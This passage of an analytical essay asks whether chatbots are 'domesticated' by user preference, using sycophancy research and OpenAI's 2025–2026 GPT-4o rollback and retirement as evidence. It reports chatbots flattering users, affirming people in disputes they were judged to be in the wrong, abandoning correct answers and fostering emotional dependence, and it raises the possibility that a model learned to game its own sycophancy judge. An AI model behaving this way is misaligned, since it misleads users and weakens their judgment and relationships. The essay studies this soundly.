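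Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, trace this idea through Darwin's work. In his 1868 book on domestication, Darwin describes unconscious selection as preserving the traits people care about and, indirectly, others that may have no use, so it can make breeds differ in ways no breeder intended. It may even change a breed more than methodical selection does, because no fixed goal limits the result. They read Darwin as placing methodical, unconscious and natural selection on a continuum, with no sharp line between artificial and natural selection.

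Much of what happens to chatbots looks like unconscious selection. Someone who clicks thumbs-up likes the answer and probably isn't thinking about changing the next model. A company may launch a version because its test numbers rose, without knowing why they did. Their choices may therefore favor flattery without either of them intending it.

Unconscious selection complicates Boudry and Friederich's argument. They mention it as Darwin's link between breeding and natural selection, but they rely on selectors' foresight to keep harmful traits out, and foresight can do that only for traits someone is watching. Unconscious selection also complicates Hendrycks's argument, because people still control reproduction. Once a company notices flattery and starts testing for it, it can methodically select against it.

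In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) challenge the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control. They argue that these species arose from a wider range of interactions with people. If they are right, calling chatbots domesticated doesn't show that anyone planned their traits.

### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that user preferences affect which chatbots companies build, and that companies still decide what to release. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about facts:

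1. **Do users reward traits that harm them?** If people usually notice the harm and leave, competition should improve chatbots as it improved airlines. If they prefer a harmful trait even when a better alternative is available, competition will favor the harm.
2. **Can a developer remove a trait that users like?** A breeder in control should be able to remove it and keep it out at a bearable cost, whereas Hendrycks's argument implies that it will return or that users will leave.
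3. **Does competition push rival firms the same way?** Boudry expects many selectors to produce variety, while Hendrycks expects competitors to copy whatever wins.
4. **Do unrewarded traits change too?** Engineers who understand their systems well should get roughly what they aimed for. Side effects that nobody rewarded or wanted would suggest something closer to unconscious selection.
5. **Do traits spread between models?** If each model's manner depends only on its own developer's choices, a company can correct its own mistakes. If developers build on one another's models or train on their output, a trait can outlast the decision of the company that first favored it to get rid of it.

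## Whether users reward agreement over accuracy

High ratings for agreement don't prove that people reward flattery, because a reply that confirms a correct belief is a good reply. The relevant cases are those where the user is mistaken or has behaved badly, and a chatbot can't both please them and be candid. Researchers know much more about which reply users prefer at the time than about whether they still prefer it after living with the results.

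### Early evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tested five chatbots and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. One early version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so the researchers asked whether the feedback was partly to blame.

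They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered when the others stayed the same:

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

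Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but people also favored truthful replies.

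Six points is about the same as the 55% lean in the business-plan example, which training could turn from an occasional habit into the usual response.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers compared a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the mistaken user to a correction. The reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did so much less often when the correction explained the error, though still 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder.

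The human part of this experiment is an imperfect test of flattery. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have found agreement more attractive. But the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 drafts for its high score, which probably made it more convincing than what an ordinary user would see. The experiment mainly shows that people without access to a reference source can believe a false claim when it is argued well.

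The reward model did not always increase sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of several drafts, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

### When the user is wrong

The 2023 analysis counted agreement with users' correct and mistaken beliefs together. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, separated the two. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The team used the grader on HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and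 Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
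| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and argue that this undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Community Alignment annotators sometimes penalized unwarranted validation, most clearly when users made unsupported claims about themselves (a gap of −7.7 points).

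That reading fits Community Alignment well but Chatbot Arena less well. Among the claim types for which the paper reports Arena results, the gap is largest, at 23.4 points, for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Arena voters also resemble ordinary customers more than the other two groups do, since they come to the site by choice and vote for whatever they like, including a reply's style.

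How weak this preference is also depends on how much training amplifies it. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% preference is slightly larger than the one that training amplified in the business-plan example, but the comparison is rough because validating replies may also have been better in other ways, and many of them were right to agree.

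The differences between datasets lend some support to the view that chatbots are products under human control. A developer decides whom to ask, which conversations to show them and what instructions to give, and these choices seem to affect how strongly the data favor agreement. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one choice, because the datasets also contain different prompts and replies.

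Sycophancy can also increase without any new feedback from users. The same researchers found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot's sycophancy alone is therefore weak evidence that its users asked for it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Users can look up a disputed fact, but they have no similar way to check advice about a quarrel with a friend. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had decided against the poster in every case, but eleven leading chatbots affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

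The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them, and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set either to affirm what they had done or to disapprove of it.

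Participants answered on seven-point scales. After the live chat, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

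Participants also liked the chatbot that had this effect on them. In the live chat, they rated the quality of its replies about 0.5 points higher and their likelihood of returning to it about 0.6 points higher. In the imagined disputes, the gains were 0.6 to 0.9 points for quality and 0.8 to 1.0 for returning. Participants also trusted it more. Training on such ratings, or using them to decide whether to launch a model, would favor the chatbot that left people less willing to make amends.

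These experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't fully separate a taste for flattery from a dislike of criticism. The researchers reasonably omitted one because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live study, nobody outside the conversation judged who had been right, so some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support. That study shows more clearly that people prefer agreement than that they prefer it to accuracy. The imagined disputes come closer to showing a preference for agreement over accuracy, if we accept the Reddit verdict as accurate.

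*Science* readers could also overestimate the commercial effect. The paper says that sycophancy "drives engagement", but the experiments recorded people's stated intentions after a single session and did not track whether they came back.

People may know about flattery in general and still miss it in their own case. Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centered and morally dogmatic. Participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Endorsement also raised their trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm and humanlike than when it was neutral and machinelike. This difference was barely statistically significant, but it would make sense if a friendly tone made the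 flattery easier to spot.

If people penalize only the flattery they recognize, their ratings will discourage gushing praise but not calm, well-argued agreement. A developer could then receive fewer complaints without giving users more candid advice.

### Ratings before and after regret

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study, later worked with McCain and other colleagues on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. The concept is broader than sycophancy, but sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality. The risk of such distortion was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

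The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three forms and across subjects such as relationships and health.

When conversations contained signs that harm had occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which is what we'd expect if they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to complain that "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

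The data only partly support the conclusion that users correct their ratings once they learn the consequences, because the classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret in a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Someone who regretted the message but never told Claude would not appear in the low-rated group. The thumbs-up also applied to a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid version. Even so, the contrast suggests that ratings reflect regret only when users recognize the mistake before they rate and bother to report it.

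Anthropic's own reward model did not simply reproduce this preference. In a separate test, the researchers had a Claude model draft 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, and kept the 360 that did so most often as prompts. They then sampled 32 replies to each prompt and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Stronger selection neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies by much. A company can therefore weaken the link between what users prefer and what training rewards. But this reward model didn't reliably discourage disempowering replies, and the prompts were artificial.

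### Liking and wanting over a month

Preferences can also change because the novelty wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship, through jokes, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. Seeking a relationship is different from sycophancy, since a warm friend can disagree with you, but both can win quick approval.

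The researchers identified a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts to control the trait. This gave them five versions, from cold and formal at −1 to intensely warm at +1, with the unaltered model at 0. They randomly assigned participants to versions, so differences in outcome between the groups should come from the treatment.

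In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cool ones by about the same amount. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions. A developer who tested only first impressions would therefore have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

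While liking declined, signs of attachment grew. The researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the urge to keep seeking it. They measured wanting partly by how sad participants felt when conversations ended. That sadness was about six points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

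About 23% of participants in the longer trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cool one would add one person to this group. The warm versions had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health. In a behavioral test, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the warm and cool groups did not differ significantly overall.

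Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at the most intense setting. This is good evidence that users can find a chatbot too friendly, although it doesn't show that they object to too much agreement. It also gives developers little reason to remove warmth altogether. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about 0.3, below the point at which users began to object.

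The month-long trial is useful for the dispute between market selection and product design because it separates satisfaction from attachment, two signals that companies often combine. The same user could become less satisfied and more attached. A company that responds to falling satisfaction will make the chatbot less warm, but one that responds to return visits may keep the warmth even after users have stopped enjoying it, if attachment brings them back.

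### From ratings to market share

User ratings can change a chatbot even if no one switches products. If users rate agreeable replies higher and developers train on those ratings, the next version becomes more agreeable for every user, including those who would have preferred candor. Ratings can influence selection both among replies during training and among candidate versions. There is fairly good evidence that this selection could favor sycophancy, especially in personal advice.

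A market effect also requires users to notice a difference between products, have a suitable alternative, and care enough about the difference to stay or leave because of it. Someone may give a blunt reply a low rating but keep the subscription because the chatbot writes good code. Another person may enjoy a flattering chatbot but still cancel when the price rises. If the leading chatbots all flatter to a similar degree, customers can't select among them on that trait, because Lewontin's condition of variation isn't met.

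The size and direction of the market effect are uncertain. If enjoyment fades, a flattering product could end up with fewer users than its early ratings led the company to expect. But users who become attached could stay even after their ratings fall. Kirk's participants followed a schedule of daily conversations, so the trial couldn't show which of them would have stopped on their own.

A long randomized trial would help settle whether users reward agreement over accuracy. A company would randomly assign new users to versions with different levels of sycophancy, including a neutral one, that were otherwise as similar as possible. It would track who still used the product after six months or a year, what they paid for and whether they had moved to a competitor. Companies already run A/B tests, and this one would only need to run for much longer.

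Such a study would also have to ask users to judge the same advice again some weeks later, once they had seen how things turned out. Another group could read a candid reply alongside the flattering one, or a short explanation of sycophancy, before choosing which version to keep. If users reversed their preferences after the delay or the added information, their original ratings would look like mistakes that better-informed customers could correct. If they still chose flattery, companies would find it harder to solve the problem by giving customers what they want.

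The trial would have to be large. Suppose that 60% of users normally stay for six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. To detect a rise to 61%, they would need about 37,500. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had roughly 400 people for each version of the model. Yet a single percentage point matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the companies best able to run this trial also have the most at stake in its result.

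Hendrycks's view would gain support if the more sycophantic versions kept more users for a year, particularly users who had tried a candid alternative. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with airlines would look stronger if candid versions caught up in retention as users learned which advice had served them well. If retention hardly varied with sycophancy, companies could make their chatbots more candid without losing many users, and any remaining flattery would come more from how they train and test their models than from customer pressure.

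## Whether OpenAI could remove a trait that ChatGPT users liked

No company has published a trial like that, but in April 2025, August 2025 and February 2026 OpenAI withdrew versions of ChatGPT that some people liked. These withdrawals help show whether a developer can remove a popular trait and keep it out, although OpenAI did not design them as tests and has not released most of the data.

### How GPT-4o learned from users' choices

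OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) attribute much of the model's popularity to its training on users' choices. They report, in a passage that ziyunli reproduces on a personal site, that ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the answers. Employees called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

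LUPO acts at the first of the four stages, selection among replies in training. It also has customers judge the replies instead of paid labelers. Labelers follow written instructions about what makes a reply good, but customers can pick a reply for any reason, including that it was pleasant to read.

Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Users were therefore probably rewarding the model's manner, or some kind of helpfulness those tests didn't measure. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. But the model was popular with users, and engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates.

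The company used the method again on its next model because the method had produced a popular model, which is a small example of what Hendrycks calls retention. It's also an ordinary management decision, since the engineers had heard the warnings and could have reduced the weight of user signals. The account comes from unnamed people involved in the training, and OpenAI doesn't mention LUPO in its post-mortem of what happened next.

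### The update of April 2025

For an update planned for April 2025, OpenAI engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

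The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, according to OpenAI. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (An earlier statement from OpenAI implied that thumbs data already played some part in training, so the separate reward may have been new rather than the data.)

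OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but the formula from the business-plan example shows how several harmless-looking changes could add up. Suppose again that the model flatters 20% of the time before training and that β is 0.1. The primary reward scores the flattering reply 0.2 lower than the candid one, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.4 higher. If thumbs carry 10% of the weight, the net reward for flattery is

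0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.14

and training cuts flattery to about 6%. A change that raises the thumbs' share to 20% would leave flattery at about 10%, an increase that reviewers could easily miss. Three such changes together would raise the share to 40% and the net reward to +0.04. Flattery would then reach about 27%, which is more than before training, even though the primary reward penalizes it as much as ever.

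User preference then affected the second stage, the choice among candidate versions. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a candidate that employees later called HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. A spokesperson defended the measure, saying that people return to a useful product.

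HH still had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

In OpenAI's own, milder account, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. This difference affects the comparison with breeding. If the team had identified the problem, OpenAI knowingly released a flattering model because users liked it, but if the team had only a vague feeling, the release looks more like Darwin's unconscious selection.

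According to both accounts, OpenAI had good test scores and happy test users, but its testers had doubts, and it launched anyway. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that might have supported those doubts, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of intended behavior, already included a rule against flattering people. Without a test attached, that rule had little influence on the choice between candidates.

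OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

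The people who tried HH before launch and liked it may not have disagreed much with the public, which seemed to hate it. An A/B test combines the reactions of everyone in it, including mild ones, so mild approval from many people can outweigh strong objections from a few. Complaints on social media come from people who feel strongly, and others who see the examples they post learn to recognize flattery they might have missed in their own conversations.

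The rollback shows that OpenAI could withdraw a model within days, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company could remove a trait that users liked. OpenAI's most vocal customers were already demanding the withdrawal, so it risked little by complying.

### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI replaced its most flattering model with a version from late March, known internally as GG. GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company chose GG over an older version because GG had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the older version would have lacked.

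GG was then the default model for people who used ChatGPT daily and at length. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Individual cases can't show how many of these crises a less agreeable model would have prevented, but they do show how serious the harm from keeping the default could be.

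Shortly after the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI kept this last promise, staff could overrule user preference at the second stage. The promise doesn't affect the first stage, where user signals could still make flattery more likely in every candidate the staff chose from.

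### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI changed the first stage with GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, reports that OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In the example above, this adds a third reward that directly penalizes flattery.

OpenAI then tested the models offline on a fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad reply, where a lower score is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (about 64% lower), and the slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy online, in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

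These figures are good evidence that OpenAI could reduce the trait a lot once it decided to, but they have two weaknesses. First, OpenAI trained the model on sycophancy scores and then reported sycophancy scores, without stating whether the same automated judge produced both. If it did, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that judge scores well. Second, the figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of summer 2025. OpenAI published no score for HH or for the GPT-4o of 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of the earlier increase GPT-5 reversed.

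Some outside evidence supports the improvement. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models in October 2025. They judged GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still had trouble noticing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Recognizing distress and avoiding flattery are different skills, but a model that validates whatever users say will be bad at both.

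OpenAI meant to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman announced that paying customers could keep it. He told them on Reddit that "we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Fortune). He added that the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

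This choice belongs to the third stage, selection among released models. Users clearly got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it, and they did so mainly by complaining. OpenAI hasn't said how many canceled their subscriptions or threatened to. The company only partly reversed its decision, since GPT-5 remained the default and free users didn't get GPT-4o back.

It is also unclear whether the protesters wanted GPT-4o's flattery. According to OpenAI (2026), some needed more time to move creative work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Others said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. People can miss a friendly tone without missing false praise, but GPT-4o had both, so bringing it back for its warmth also brought back its flattery.

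### Competition and the "code red" memo

By October 2025, OpenAI's managers were treating the loss of warmth as a business problem. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

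In the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and described its faster version as more conversational. The company later acknowledged that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

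Altman raised the alarm to "code red" on December 1, 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes an internal memo in which he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay projects such as autonomous agents and advertising. Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he wanted to improve speed, reliability and personalization, but Bloomberg's sources said he hadn't specified exactly which fixes should come first.

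The Journal later reported that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean that OpenAI would rely on user feedback to increase engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The worry is reasonable because the same kind of data had helped cause the trouble in April. But the phrase could also describe what OpenAI had promised after the rollback, which was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the code red, and *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish* (Nusca, 2025) quotes him as calling it "a way of forcing company focus".

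The code red shows how selection among firms can affect the earlier stages. Rivals were gaining on OpenAI, so its chief executive wanted to learn more from what users liked, which could change which replies training rewards and which candidates the company launches. This can happen whenever managers expect to lose customers, even if no rival drives OpenAI out of business.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

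On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was doing so because its newer models now had the personality improvements people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time the company went ahead despite protests, including thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman as a guest.

The 0.1% figure for GPT-4o could still represent many people. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that it could mean about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. But the announcement doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. If it refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly, it means about 800,000.

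Most users also had no access to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, for instance, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Even paying customers had to select it, and most people stay with a product's default. Anyone who moved to GPT-5.2 because it had become warmer would count as no longer wanting GPT-4o, although they had got much of what they wanted.

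By February 2026, removing GPT-4o was cheap. If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had all left, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, which is little for a company valued at $500 billion a few months earlier. Boudry and Friederich's view requires only that a developer can afford to remove a popular trait, and OpenAI could. But the removal was cheap partly because OpenAI had spent half a year making the replacement more like GPT-4o.

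### Whether sycophancy stayed low

The best evidence on whether flattery returned would be the sycophancy score from the GPT-5 system card, repeated for each later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) don't include a sycophancy score, and neither do the safety sections of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May. The opening safety overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, deals mostly with cyberattacks, misuse and whether the model stays within its authority, and doesn't mention sycophancy.

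In October 2025, however, OpenAI had started publishing two related measures. One tests how a model responds to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and the other tests whether it encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced them with a GPT-5 update that more than 170 mental health experts had helped prepare, and reported that undesired responses fell by 65–80%.

The table shows the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy, so higher is better. The first two columns of scores come from fixed conversations, where OpenAI judged only the model's last reply. The other two come from a newer method, where a simulated user responds to the model and OpenAI judges every reply. Because the methods differ, scores are comparable only within a column.

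| Model | Mental health, fixed | Emotional reliance, fixed | Mental health, simulated | Emotional reliance, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.832 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.985 | 0.992 |

The fixed tests show a large improvement in October, then a partial reversal with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made more conversational. In these deliberately hard conversations, the failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early measurements with real users also showed a possible decline on emotional reliance, which could have been due to chance, and a possible slight improvement on mental health. The reversal is the clearest sign in OpenAI's published figures that giving users the warmth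 they asked for had a downside. GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in other ways too, so the figures don't prove that warmth was the cause.

The decline didn't last. In simulated conversations that OpenAI reported in March 2026, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.1 on both measures, although the company had kept the friendlier style. GPT-5.5 Instant scored about the same as GPT-5.3, with a statistically insignificant drop in its emotional reliance score. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18. If demand for warmth was pushing the models back toward encouraging dependence, OpenAI was able to counter it, at least as measured by its own tests.

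Those tests can't show whether everyday flattery came back. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the system card of a related model, notes that the measures only record whether a model violated policy. A chatbot that tells someone their weak business plan has potential violates no mental health policy and creates no dependence. Such flattery could become more common each year without changing the numbers in the table.

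The few outside measurements are hard to interpret. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, gives GPT-5.2 a sycophancy rate of 53 and GPT-4o a rate of 34, the opposite of what we would expect from OpenAI's figures. If each rate comes from 100 test items, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. But this is only one benchmark, its definition of sycophancy may differ from OpenAI's, and the GPT-4o available to programmers may not be the version that ChatGPT users complained about. The result is therefore little more than a reason to want more independent tests.

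Anthropic has also reported progress. According to wphillipmoore (2026), in *R0057/2026-04-01/C018*, a fact-checking note, the company found that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. The note is a secondhand report of Anthropic's test of its own models. In the Wizwand table, two of Google's Gemini 3 models scored 68 and 53. These numbers come from different tests, so we can't use them to determine which company's models flatter least or whether the whole industry has improved.

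### How well each view fits

Boudry and Friederich's view accounts well for what OpenAI was able to do. The company withdrew HH within days, cut measured sycophancy by about two-thirds in GPT-5, and retired GPT-4o over the objections of its most devoted users. A model's popularity never prevented the company from changing it. OpenAI chose to restore GPT-4o, and it kept control over who could use the model and for how long.

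Hendrycks's view accounts better for what OpenAI wanted to do. User approval led it to launch a model that its own testers doubted. Four months later, user protests led it to restore a model it had meant to retire, and in the autumn, competitive pressure led it to make the replacement friendlier. The most direct evidence is the message in which Turley, a manager, blamed the safer model for failing to connect with users while rivals were gaining. Hendrycks would expect such pressure to return after each correction, and it returned within weeks of GPT-5's launch.

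Warmth did return to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has acknowledged why. There is no comparable evidence after August 2025 that flattery returned, and pressure to restore a trait does not show that it came back. A warm tone and agreement with the user varied independently in the experiments, so OpenAI may have found a way to sell warmth without flattery.

The personality settings may have helped. OpenAI argued after the rollback that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. If users who want a friendly chatbot can select one, they have less reason to demand that everyone's chatbot become friendlier. That would support Boudry's expectation that many selectors produce variety. But the people who most enjoy validation can choose the most validating setting, and they may be the ones validation harms most.

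It's also unclear how much OpenAI's commercial position depended on ChatGPT's manner. The Decoder reported that around the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscribers kept leaving. But OpenAI missed its sales goals in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, who probably cared more about code quality than praise. If companies compete mostly on abilities like coding, candor may hurt OpenAI's business less than its managers feared.

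On balance, the case suggests that developers can remove a trait users like, at least when the trait has become a public embarrassment. It is much weaker evidence that they can keep the trait out while competitors are gaining, because OpenAI hasn't published the measurements that would show whether it has done so.

### Data that would separate the two views

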